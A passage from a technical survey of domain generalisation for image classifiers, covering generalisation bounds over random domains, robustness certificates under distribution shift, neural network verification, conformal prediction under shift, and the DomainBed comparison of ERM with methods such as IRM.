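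The learner picks the classifier whose largest error over the training domains is smallest. Suppose some classifier in the class has error below $\tau-\Delta$ in almost every domain, with a little to spare for errors of measurement. If the dimension is $d$ and the learner sees $n$ random domains, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen classifier has error above $\tau$ in a share of new domains of at most

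$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The proof extends the counting argument. A classifier that fails in more than a share $\gamma$ of domains passes in all $n$ randomly drawn domains with probability below $(1-\gamma)^n$. The dimension limits the number of pass-fail patterns that the class can produce on a sample of domains, and this number replaces the 20 classifiers in the earlier example. To limit failures to 5% of hospitals with a dimension of 10, the learner needs about $10/0.05=200$ hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithms.

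The lower bound has the same form without the $\log^2 n$. For each shattered domain, Dwork, Hu and Shao add a twin, which mixes very easy examples with a copy of the domain whose labels are reversed. No classifier does well on both twins, so the learner has to see which of them occurs. The proof shows that the share of bad domains is at least $d/(16n)$, so the case above needs at least 13 hospitals. The result is for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter target. With $\tau=30\%$ and a margin of 10 points, it applies to errors below about 22%. The two bounds agree on how the requirement grows, but the gap between 13 and 200 or more hospitals is too wide to give a usable number.

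Pooled training (ERM) can fail here even with unlimited data. Suppose one classifier has 30% error in every domain, and another has 0% error in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 25%. Minimising the largest error across training domains selects the first if the training set includes at least one of the bad domains, which happens with 97% probability in a sample of five.

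The domain shattering dimension is at most of order $v\log(1/\Delta)$, where $v$ is the class's VC dimension. Any class that can be learned from a single domain can therefore also generalise across random domains, given enough of them. For a network with a VC dimension of a million, this bound is no help, since no one has data from millions of hospitals. The actual dimension may be far smaller if hospitals resemble one another, but Dwork, Hu and Shao note that it is generally hard to compute. The assumption that one classifier does well in every domain is also strong, and training data can refute it but can't establish that it holds for the rest of the population.

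### Returning more than one label

When the label for an image can differ between domains, a predictor can return a set of labels instead of just one. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* counts a predictor as successful in a domain if, for every label, its sets include that label for at least 90% of the images that have it. A predictor that always returned every label would meet this requirement but be useless, so the paper's method, SET-COVER, minimises the average set size while requiring 90% coverage for each label in each training domain. It enforces these requirements with adjustable multipliers, as MBDG does for invariance.

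The theory again assumes random domains, and the number needed depends on a dimension $d$, but there is no margin between passing and failing. The learner needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ domains to estimate the share of failures to within $\epsilon$ for all predictors at once. The paper's negative result is that $d$ is infinite for linear predictors with two or more features when the domains are unrestricted. This is consistent with the finite dimension in Dwork, Hu and Shao, because their bound also grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. Under the Gaussian assumption behind the paper's positive result, the number of domains needed is finite. With two labels, 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about 40,000, times an unstated constant.

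The experiments used far fewer domains, and the results vary. On satellite images in three categories, ERM passed in 8% of test domains and SET-COVER in 72%, with an average of 1.10 labels per image. On the tumour images, ERM passed in 63% and SET-COVER in 71%, with an average of 1.05 labels per image. A method based on conformal prediction, which sets a separate cut-off for each training domain, passed in 93%, but it returned an average of 1.79 of the two possible labels, so most images received both labels and no decision. Each domain in the tumour test was a single patient, and a test patient could come from a hospital that also supplied training patients, so the result bears on new patients more than on new hospitals.

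### When the domains are not random

The assumption of random draws fails if someone chooses hospitals by convenience, or if the target is a rural clinic unlike any research hospital. The weaker guarantee in *Rural Readiness* still applies, because Dwork and colleagues let an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. That guarantee is relative to the worst of the rules that have low error in every training domain, and it requires only that at least one such rule exists.

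The new result reduces the number of labelled examples needed. For $k$ training domains and a class with VC dimension $v$, the strict version, which rejects a rule that fails in any training domain, needs of the order of $kv$ examples, because a bad rule might fail at only one hospital. If a rule is instead allowed to fail in a fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, the requirement falls to the order of $v/\gamma$, which does not depend on $k$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma=1\%$, this is a tenfold reduction. The learner can use a random sample of a few hundred hospitals, since a rule that fails at more than 1% of all the hospitals is likely to fail at one or more in the sample.

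The relaxation enlarges the set of surviving rules, so the worst of them, which the learner has to match, may be worse than before. The relaxation also applies to random domains, where it reduces the number of labelled examples that Dwork, Hu and Shao's method needs by about a factor of $k$. The number of domains still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, so needing fewer labels does not make up for having too few hospitals. The bound on the share of bad new domains also increases by $\gamma$.

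### Similar domains and curved feature spaces

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, return to random draws and average risk, and ask which properties of the learned features reduce the number of domains needed. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels, and a class that fits them well can also fit accidents of the training data. Their bound on the gap between new-domain risk and training risk has one complexity term for the examples and another for the domains. It also has two terms for bad luck in sampling, one of which shrinks with the number of examples per domain. The other depends on the number of domains $m$ and, by their concentration inequality, equals

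$$2\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\,\ln(2/\delta)}{K\,m}} .$$

$C$ measures how far any domain's features can be from the average over all domains. It is 10 for ten equally common hospitals whose features never overlap, and it approaches 1 as the hospitals become alike. $K$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space, and the theorem requires it to be positive, as on a sphere. A standard Gaussian distribution of features has $K=1$. With that value, $C=10$ and $\delta=5\%$, this term falls to 0.1 only at about 13,000 domains.

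The theorem also assumes covariate shift. $C$ must hold for every possible target domain, so its value cannot be determined from the training hospitals. An earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues restate, does not require a curvature condition. It is part of an argument that ERM is close to the best possible.

In the experiments, an encoder placed the features on spheres of adjustable radius. On three image collections, using smaller spheres, which have greater curvature, usually reduced the difference between target and training error, as did adding training domains. Neither trend held in one collection when photographs were the target domain. The results are consistent with the theory, but each collection has too few domains to test the theory's rates.

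### Bounds that contain a distance to the target

An older type of bound needs no population of domains. It states that the risk in a target domain $T$ is at most the risk in a source domain $S$ plus a distance between the two. The best-known version comes from work on domain adaptation by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010. In the simplified form that Dwork, Hu and Shao use, the distance is the largest difference in error that any classifier in the class $\mathcal H$ shows between the domains:

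$$\operatorname{err}_T(h)\le\operatorname{err}_S(h)+d_{\mathcal H}(S,T),\qquad d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\operatorname{err}_S(h)-\operatorname{err}_T(h)\big| .$$

The inequality is true by definition, but ColoredMNIST shows that minimising the bound can select the wrong rule. Let $S$ be the pooled training data, $T$ the test domain and $\mathcal H$ the colour and digit rules. The distance is the largest change in error between $S$ and $T$ for any rule in $\mathcal H$. Here it is 75 points, because the colour rule's error rises from 15% to 90%. The bound adds this same distance to each rule's training error. This gives 90% for the colour rule, which is its exact test error, and 100% for the digit rule, whose error is 25% in both domains. A learner who minimised the bound would therefore choose the colour rule, although the digit rule has a much lower test error.

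The original version needs no target labels to estimate the distance, because it uses unlabelled inputs from both domains. However, it adds a term that does depend on the target's labels: the lowest combined error that any single classifier has in the two domains.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one domain's features must move for their distribution to match the other's. Their bound adds two terms to the source risk, one for a change in label frequencies and one for a change in the features within each label. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of tumour images and 2% of healthy ones, and half of the source images show a tumour, so its source error is 6%. If tumours make up 90% of the target images and the features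 within each label stay the same, the first term is $0.4\times10\%+0.4\times2\%=4.8\%$ and the second is zero. The bound is then 10.8%, against a true error of 9.2%.

That calculation requires the target's label frequencies, and the second term requires its features. Yeom and colleagues therefore hold out each training domain in turn and treat it as the target. This measures how far apart the training hospitals are, which may differ from their distance to a new hospital. A fourth hospital could use the same scanner as the first, or one that none of the others has. The training data would be the same in either case, even though the distance to the target would differ.

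Their theorem linking the feature term to a training loss does not close this gap. It bounds the feature distance by the sum of the training loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. But two distributions in a space can never be further apart than its diameter, so the bound holds whatever the training loss is, and it gives no reason to expect that reducing the loss will reduce the distance.

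Distances are more useful for describing a population. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that if every domain lies within half the margin of one of $c$ reference domains, the domain shattering dimension is at most $c$. If three types of scanner accounted for nearly all the differences between hospitals, the dimension would be at most 3, but someone would still have to know that there are only three types. For a single new hospital, the laboratory can measure the distance between inputs once the hospital supplies unlabelled slides, but the hospital is then no longer an unseen domain. Once the hospital supplies labelled slides, the laboratory can measure the error directly and doesn't need the bound.

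## Certifying a trained model against a stated set of shifts

The shift specification limits in advance how far a new hospital's data can be from the training data, so certification doesn't require measuring that distance. The proof concerns the finished model, so the same procedure applies to networks trained by ERM, IRM or MBDG, although a fragile network gets a weak certificate or none.

### Bounds that use only a distance

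The simplest certificate uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)| .$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Accuracy is the probability that the model labels an image correctly, so it falls by at most this distance when the distribution shifts. A model with 95% accuracy on the original distribution has at least 85% on any distribution at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 1, the bound is below zero, so it gives no guarantee.

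The only information the bound uses about the model is its accuracy before the shift, so it can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. The +90% and −90% domains of ColoredMNIST differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, and the distance between them is 0.8. For the colour rule the bound is 90% − 80% = 10%, which is exactly its accuracy in the test domain. For the digit rule the bound is 75% − 80% = −5%, although its accuracy stays at 75%.

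Ordinary changes to images can also produce the maximum distance. Suppose a new scanner makes every slide slightly bluer than any slide from the old scanner. The probability that a slide is bluer than all those from the old scanner is then 0 for the old scanner and 1 for the new one, so the distance is 1 however faint the blue cast is. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to avoid such distances for data unlike the training data.

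Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance $H$, which also compares probabilities. Their certificate treats the model as a black box. It requires a bounded loss and the model's losses on held-out data, but no access to the network's weights. For accuracy, a bound of this kind follows from the fact that sorting images into "right" and "wrong" cannot increase the distance. If the accuracy is $a$ before the shift and $b$ after it, then

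$$\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\ \ge\ 1-H^2 .$$

With $a=95\%$ and $H^2=0.05$, $b$ is at least 73%. Converting the same $H$ into a limit on total variation would guarantee only 64%. The Hellinger distance still reaches its maximum when two hospitals have no images in common, and the user has to supply the value of $H$.

### Measuring how far images move

The Wasserstein distance, here the average distance that images must move, stays small for a faint blue cast. To convert it into a bound on risk, one also has to know how quickly the loss can change as an image moves. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is an upper limit on that rate. If every image keeps its label as it moves, and the average movement is at most $\rho$, then

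$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L\rho .$$

With $L=2$ and $\rho=0.05$, the risk rises by at most 0.1. With $L=1{,}000$ and the same $\rho$, the bound is 50, which is too large to be useful. Kumar and colleagues point out that $L$ becomes extremely large for deep networks.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states this inequality for covariate shift in the usual sense, but covariate shift alone is not enough for it to hold. Suppose a classifier calls every image healthy. Its output never changes, so $L=0$. If tumours are slightly darker than healthy tissue, an increase in the share of darker images from 10% to 90% is a covariate shift over a short distance. The classifier's error rises from 10% to 90%, yet the inequality implies that it cannot rise. The proof wrongly keeps the label probabilities fixed while the image changes. The inequality does hold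 if each image keeps its label when it changes, which is the assumption MBDG makes about its transformation model.

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the idea during training. It minimises the largest expected loss over all distributions within a stated distance of the training data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, developed a version for neural networks that charges a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement. Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of moving an image from $x$ to $x'$, and let $\rho$ limit the average cost. For any price,

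$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(f(x'),Y)-\gamma\,c(X,x')\big\}\Big].$$

To see why, consider one image that moves to $x'$. Its loss is at most the maximum in the braces plus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of its move, and the average transport cost is at most $\rho$. Adversarial training can reduce the right-hand side. However, the certificate requires the true maximum, and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find it only if $\gamma$ is large enough to make the expression in braces concave. The user therefore has to know how sharply the loss can curve, and a large $\gamma$ gives a useful bound only for small shifts.

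The radius $\rho$ is also hard to choose. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that even a radius meant to cover only sampling error depends on properties of the unknown distribution that users can rarely compute. In practice users tune the radius and lose the guarantee for the true distribution.

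### Random transformations of the input

Kumar and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants by randomising the model's input. Before classifying an image, their procedure applies a random transformation to it, such as a random change of colour. The bound on the resulting accuracy takes three steps:

1. If the Wasserstein distance is at most $\epsilon$, one can pair each original image with a shifted image that has the same label, at an average distance of at most $\epsilon$.
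2. Randomisation turns each image of a pair into a cloud of possible inputs. The chance of a correct answer differs between the two clouds by at most their total variation distance. Let $\psi(d)$ be an upper limit on this distance for images that are $d$ apart.
3. Choose $\psi$ so that it is concave, meaning that each further unit of distance adds no more than the last. The average of $\psi(d)$ over the pairs is then at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

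The result is

$$\big|\,\text{accuracy before the shift}-\text{accuracy after it}\,\big|\ \le\ \psi(\epsilon).$$

This is the total variation certificate again, but it now compares randomised inputs, which can overlap even when the original images do not.

A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The size of the shift is measured by the length of $\theta$, so doubling the red alone is a shift of at most 1. If the procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $\theta$, a shift of size $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy by at most $\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. This is 4 percentage points for a shift one tenth as large as $\sigma$, and 38 for a shift equal to $\sigma$. With more noise, the guaranteed accuracy falls more slowly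 as the shift grows, but the classifier has to classify more distorted images.

A different randomisation removes the dependence on $\epsilon$. It picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it and sets the other two to zero. Any colour-shifted version of an image gives the same three possible inputs, so $\psi=0$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this method gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

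A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. The procedure adds a uniformly random rotation, so an image and its hue-shifted version then have the same distribution. The best network reached a certified accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.

The brightness and saturation shift adds non-negative multiples of the image's average brightness and saturation to every pixel and then rescales. With uniform noise of width $a$, the loss of accuracy is certified to be at most $\epsilon/a$ for a shift of size $\epsilon$. Kumar and colleagues used a width of 12 in one comparison, which limits the loss to 10 percentage points for a shift of 1.2. They present certified accuracy as a curve that falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so no single figure is comparable to those for colour and hue.

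The networks were ResNet-110s, a standard type with 110 layers. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, and the stated confidence was 99.9%. The method requires labelled data from the original distribution and a formula for the transformation, but makes no assumption about the network.

The specification covers fewer shifts than the phrase "Wasserstein ball" suggests. Since every image must keep its label, the distance between data from two hospitals with different shares of tumours is infinite. This can be fixed by certifying accuracy on tumour images and healthy images separately and using the lower figure. The distance is also infinite for any change that the formula cannot produce, and this restriction is harder to remove. The certificate for colour therefore does not cover a scanner that changes the colours and blurs the image slightly. Kumar and colleagues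 acknowledge that predefined distances may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather.

### Verification against a learned set of shifts

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the formula with a learned generator similar in purpose to the transformation model in MBDG. The generator $G$ is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns from original images and altered versions of them. A list of eight numbers, $z$, describes the alteration. For each image $x$, the specification is the set

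$$\mathcal S(x)=\big\{\,G\big(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big)\ :\ \|z\|\le\delta\,\big\}.$$

The networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ output the mean and spread of the alterations typical for $x$. At $\delta=0$ the set contains one typical altered image, and a larger $\delta$ allows more variation around it. The task is to prove that the classifier labels every image in the set correctly.

Testing random values of $z$ cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many. Wu and colleagues instead join the generator and the classifier into one network with $z$ as its input, and ask a verification program, Marabou, whether any allowed $z$ leads to a wrong label. Marabou reasons about networks made of straight-line pieces. The generator's output layer uses sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves, so the method handles them in a loop:

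1. *Abstract.* Replace each sigmoid with a region between two straight lines that contains the whole curve over the relevant range.
2. *Search.* Look for a $z$, and values inside these regions, that together produce a wrong label. If there are none, the property is proved, because the real curves lie inside the regions.
3. *Check.* If the search finds a counterexample, compare it with the real sigmoids. If it agrees with them, the classifier really does fail on an image in the set.
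4. *Refine.* Otherwise, add a tighter bound made of two line segments that excludes the false counterexample, and search again.

Suppose a false counterexample relies on a sigmoid output of 0.7 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0.5. The new bound passes through 0.5 at that input, so the next search cannot use 0.7. The first round adds at most 30 such bounds, and the limit doubles in each later round. Adding bounds only as false counterexamples arise keeps the problem smaller than approximating every sigmoid in detail would. The loop can run out of time, leaving the user with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

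The networks were small. The largest MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, or about 109,000 parameters. The MNIST generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had two convolutional layers with three filters each and a layer of 25 units. The generators' output layers had 784 sigmoids for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, one for each value in the image.

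Wu and colleagues increased the radius $\delta$ in steps of 0.02, allowing 20 minutes for each attempt, and recorded the largest radius they could verify for each of 100 correctly classified images. For sheared MNIST digits, refinement raised the range of mean radii across the networks from 0.106–0.139 to 0.118–0.157. For fog on CIFAR-10, it raised the range from 0.154–0.273 to 0.172–0.287.

At fixed radii, the number of certified images depended strongly on the type of shift. The next table gives the number certified out of 100 images for classifiers trained by ERM.

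| Dataset and shift | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These counts exclude any images on which the verifier ran out of time, so an excluded image is not necessarily a known failure. The radii are also small compared with the generator's full range. If the eight numbers in $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, all eight fall within 0.5 of zero in fewer than one in 2,000 draws. Even the column for $\delta=0.5$ therefore covers only alterations close to the typical one.

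Verification can also be used to compare training methods, regardless of how each was meant to achieve robustness. On sheared MNIST digits, Wu and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on generated images, then tried to certify 500 correctly classified images for each method.

| Training method | Accuracy on generated images | Certified, $\delta=0.05$ | Certified, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
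| ERM | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based data augmentation | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

IRM and adversarial training had almost the same accuracy on generated images, but at $\delta=0.1$ the verifier certified only half as many predictions for IRM as for adversarial training. Average accuracy on shifted images was therefore a poor guide to how many predictions held across the whole set of shifts. Augmentation did best and was the only method trained with knowledge of the shift used in the test.

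### The reach of verification tools

Verification tools have to trade completeness against the size of the networks they can handle. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time, but Gokavarapu and colleagues (2026) state that this time can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. Incomplete verifiers can handle larger networks by approximating them, but they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Any property they do prove still holds, because the approximation includes everything the real network can do.

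*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes eight tools competing on 12 regular and 8 extended sets of problems. The sets included one on distribution shift and others built on the image collections CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The organisers capped the total time for each set at six hours. α,β-CROWN won, and Marabou came third. α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and supports transformers and other general architectures. A tool that supports an architecture may still be unable to prove useful properties of a large network that uses it.

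The program that produces a proof can also contain errors. The competition version of Marabou could report that no counterexample existed on a set of vision transformer problems where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team helped to discover the error, and the Marabou team traced it to Marabou's use of an external optimisation program. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. A hospital that relied on a single tool would have no other tool's results to check against.

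Kumar and colleagues could certify a 110-layer network because their method only runs the network many times and counts correct answers. This bounds the network's accuracy over a population, with a stated confidence. Wu and colleagues have to analyse every unit in the network, but they can prove that a particular image keeps its correct label under every shift in the set.

### Conformal prediction

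Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any trained classifier and needs only a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. For a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Give each calibration image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly on the image.
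2. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. With 999 images, the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, ignoring ties. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one will return large sets.

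The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Long and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 1,000 calibration images in each trial. Coverage, the share of test images whose prediction set contained the correct label, averaged 90.1% across trials but reached 90% in only 54.7% of them. A stricter version raises the threshold so that the target holds for most calibration sets. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 calibration images, by the same calculation that gave 59 test hospitals.

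The ranking argument fails under a shift. If a new scanner makes the classifier less certain of correct labels, their scores rise, and more of them exceed a threshold set on the old images. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) measured this in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, with a target coverage of 80%. As they changed the appearance of the images and added increasing amounts of noise, coverage fell from 72% to 24% on MNIST and from 76% to 30% on CIFAR-10. They then recalibrated with unlabelled images from the target domain, using the classifier's own predictions as labels except where it was uncertain. This raised coverage to 78% at the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, where each set contained nearly five of the ten labels on average. On MNIST, coverage reached only 53%. Because the method uses target images, it does not apply to an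 unseen domain.

### Conformal prediction with a bounded shift

The versions that Long and colleagues compare need no target data, but the user must state how much the scores can change. One specification allows a share $\rho$ of the test cases to have any score and the other scores to move by at most $\eta$. When $\eta=0$, $\rho$ limits the total variation distance between the score distributions. In that case, if $\rho=2\%$, a threshold that covers 92% of scores before a shift covers at least 90% after it, just as in the certificate for accuracy. A positive $\eta$ is added to the threshold.

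With $K$ calibration images, the stricter version also needs a margin for sampling error. To reach coverage $1-\delta$ for at least a share $1-\beta$ of calibration sets, it uses the quantile of the calibration scores at level

$$1-\delta+\rho+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}},$$

and then adds $\eta$. With $K=1{,}000$, $\delta=\beta=10\%$ and $\rho=2\%$, the level is 90% + 2% + 3.4% = 95.4%.

Long and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 1,000 clean images and tested on 49,000 corrupted ones, using Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog. The table shows results over 200 trials for the mildest motion blur. The last three methods use $\eta=0.002$ and $\rho=0.02$.

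| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials that returned all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Bounded shift, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Bounded shift, stricter guarantee | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Bounded shift, robust optimisation | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

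The robust optimisation version allows for sampling error by adding a fixed 0.02 to the threshold. Scores cannot exceed 1, so once the threshold passes 1 the method returns every label, which gives perfect coverage but no information about which label is correct.

At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the standard method's coverage dropped to 50%. The stricter conformal version met its guarantee at the two lowest severities for all three corruptions, but its coverage fell at higher severities because the shift exceeded the stated limits. Raising the limits would restore coverage but make the sets larger. Long and colleagues had also set $\eta$ and $\rho$ so that the version with an average guarantee would reach 90% at the lowest severity. This requires labelled corrupted images, which a laboratory would not have for an unseen hospital. They describe estimating the limits from data, while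 allowing for estimation error, as an open problem.

Limits on scores can also be hard to guess from a description of the shift. In another experiment, Long and colleagues predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming it would keep its speed and heading. The score was the error in metres, and the prediction set was a circle around the predicted position. The errors were almost the same in Boston and Singapore, with 90th percentiles of 23.9 and 23.7 metres. But coverage fell from the intended 90% to 66.9% when they calibrated on vehicles that drove straight and tested on vehicles that turned. With an allowance of 5 metres and 5% of cases, the stricter version covered 96.9% of the turning vehicles, but the circle's radius grew from 20.3 to 36.7 metres.

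## The case for ordinary training on broader data

Invariance penalties, learned transformations and certificates all need an assumption about how the next hospital will differ. Sceptics reply that nobody can check such an assumption in advance, and that a special training objective may reduce accuracy if the assumption is wrong. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible, pooling it, and using ordinary training with a large, carefully tuned network. The network will probably work at a hospital that resembles something in the data, and a penalty computed from the same data is unlikely to help at one that doesn't.

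### DomainBed

Most of the support for this view came from one large experiment, reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). The paper pointed out that researchers had tested their methods on different networks and datasets, and that some had not explained how they tuned those methods. It introduced DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions.

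The first version had seven image datasets. Two came from MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other styles, such as drawings. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by cameras at different locations. For every dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others.

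They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN. For each method, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are chosen rather than learned in training, such as the learning rate or the weight on a penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For all but the MNIST datasets, they used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with random crops, flips and colour changes to the images.

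The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets under three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. Group DRO gives extra weight to the training domains with the largest errors, and MMD matches feature distributions across domains, as CORAL and DANN do.

| Method | Validation images from the training domains | Leave one training domain out | Validation images from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
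| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit the larger network, image augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might also gain from these changes. Some of the advantage previously reported for special methods may therefore have come from comparing them with weak versions of ERM.

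### Choosing a model without the test domain

The three rules differ in the data they use to compare hyperparameter settings:

1. *Training-domain validation* sets aside some images from every training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain is similar to the old ones.
2. *Leave-one-domain-out* trains with each training domain held out in turn, picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that domains are random draws from one population.
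3. *Test-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden domain.

ColoredMNIST shows how much information about the hidden domain the last rule supplies. Suppose the −90% domain is hidden, and the 20 settings produce some networks that follow colour and some that follow the digit. On validation images from the training domains, the colour networks score 85% and the digit networks 75%, so the first rule picks a colour network, which scores 10% in the hidden domain. The second rule makes the same mistake, because colour also transfers well between the +90% and +80% domains. A few labelled images from the hidden domain would be enough to show that the digit networks do better there.

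When one of the other two domains is hidden, colour and label are correlated in opposite directions in the remaining pair, and ERM does best by relying on the digit. Ideal ERM networks would therefore score 75%, 75% and 10% in the three hidden domains, an average of 53.3%. The measured average under the first rule was 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. With test-domain validation, ERM rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. Some settings of IRM evidently worked, but they were not selected by the rules that used only training domains.

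ColoredMNIST also accounts for IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7% with test-domain validation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to compare methods, even though they allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain and no early stopping. They consider a method incomplete if it has no rule of its own for choosing hyperparameters. A laboratory that wants to tune IRM for an unseen hospital has no labelled slides from that hospital to use.

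Test data can influence the results even under the first two rules. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that researchers can choose the hyperparameter search range after learning which values work on the test domains. DomainBed also permits a different setting for each hidden domain, whereas a model in use has the same setting at every hospital.

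### How much room the theory leaves

An experiment cannot exclude a better method that nobody has invented. Two versions of one theoretical project address this possibility. In the first, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat domains as random draws and bound the average risk $\bar R(f)$ over new domains. With $n$ training domains, $m$ examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

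$$\bar R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{mn}+2\mathcal R_n+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss, and $\mathcal R_{mn}$ and $\mathcal R_n$ are the Rademacher complexities of the class for $mn$ examples and $n$ domains. For typical classes these shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mn}$ and $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is numerically useless for most benchmarks. With five hospitals and 90% confidence, the last term alone is 1.8, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 1,660 hospitals.

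It implies that a model for new domains should be simpler than one for familiar domains, because a learner has fewer domains than examples and can overfit to the domains more easily. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on features from DINO, a family of networks trained on images without labels. On all six datasets, the classifier that worked best on new domains was simpler than the one that worked best on familiar domains.

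Selecting models by leave-one-domain-out validation also gave better results than training-domain validation in most cases, with 45.4% against 38.8% on Terra Incognita and 74.3% against 70.6% on PACS with the larger DINO network. The two methods did equally well on VLCS. DomainBed had favoured training-domain validation, but Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of 20 trials, which they consider too few to tune a deep network reliably.

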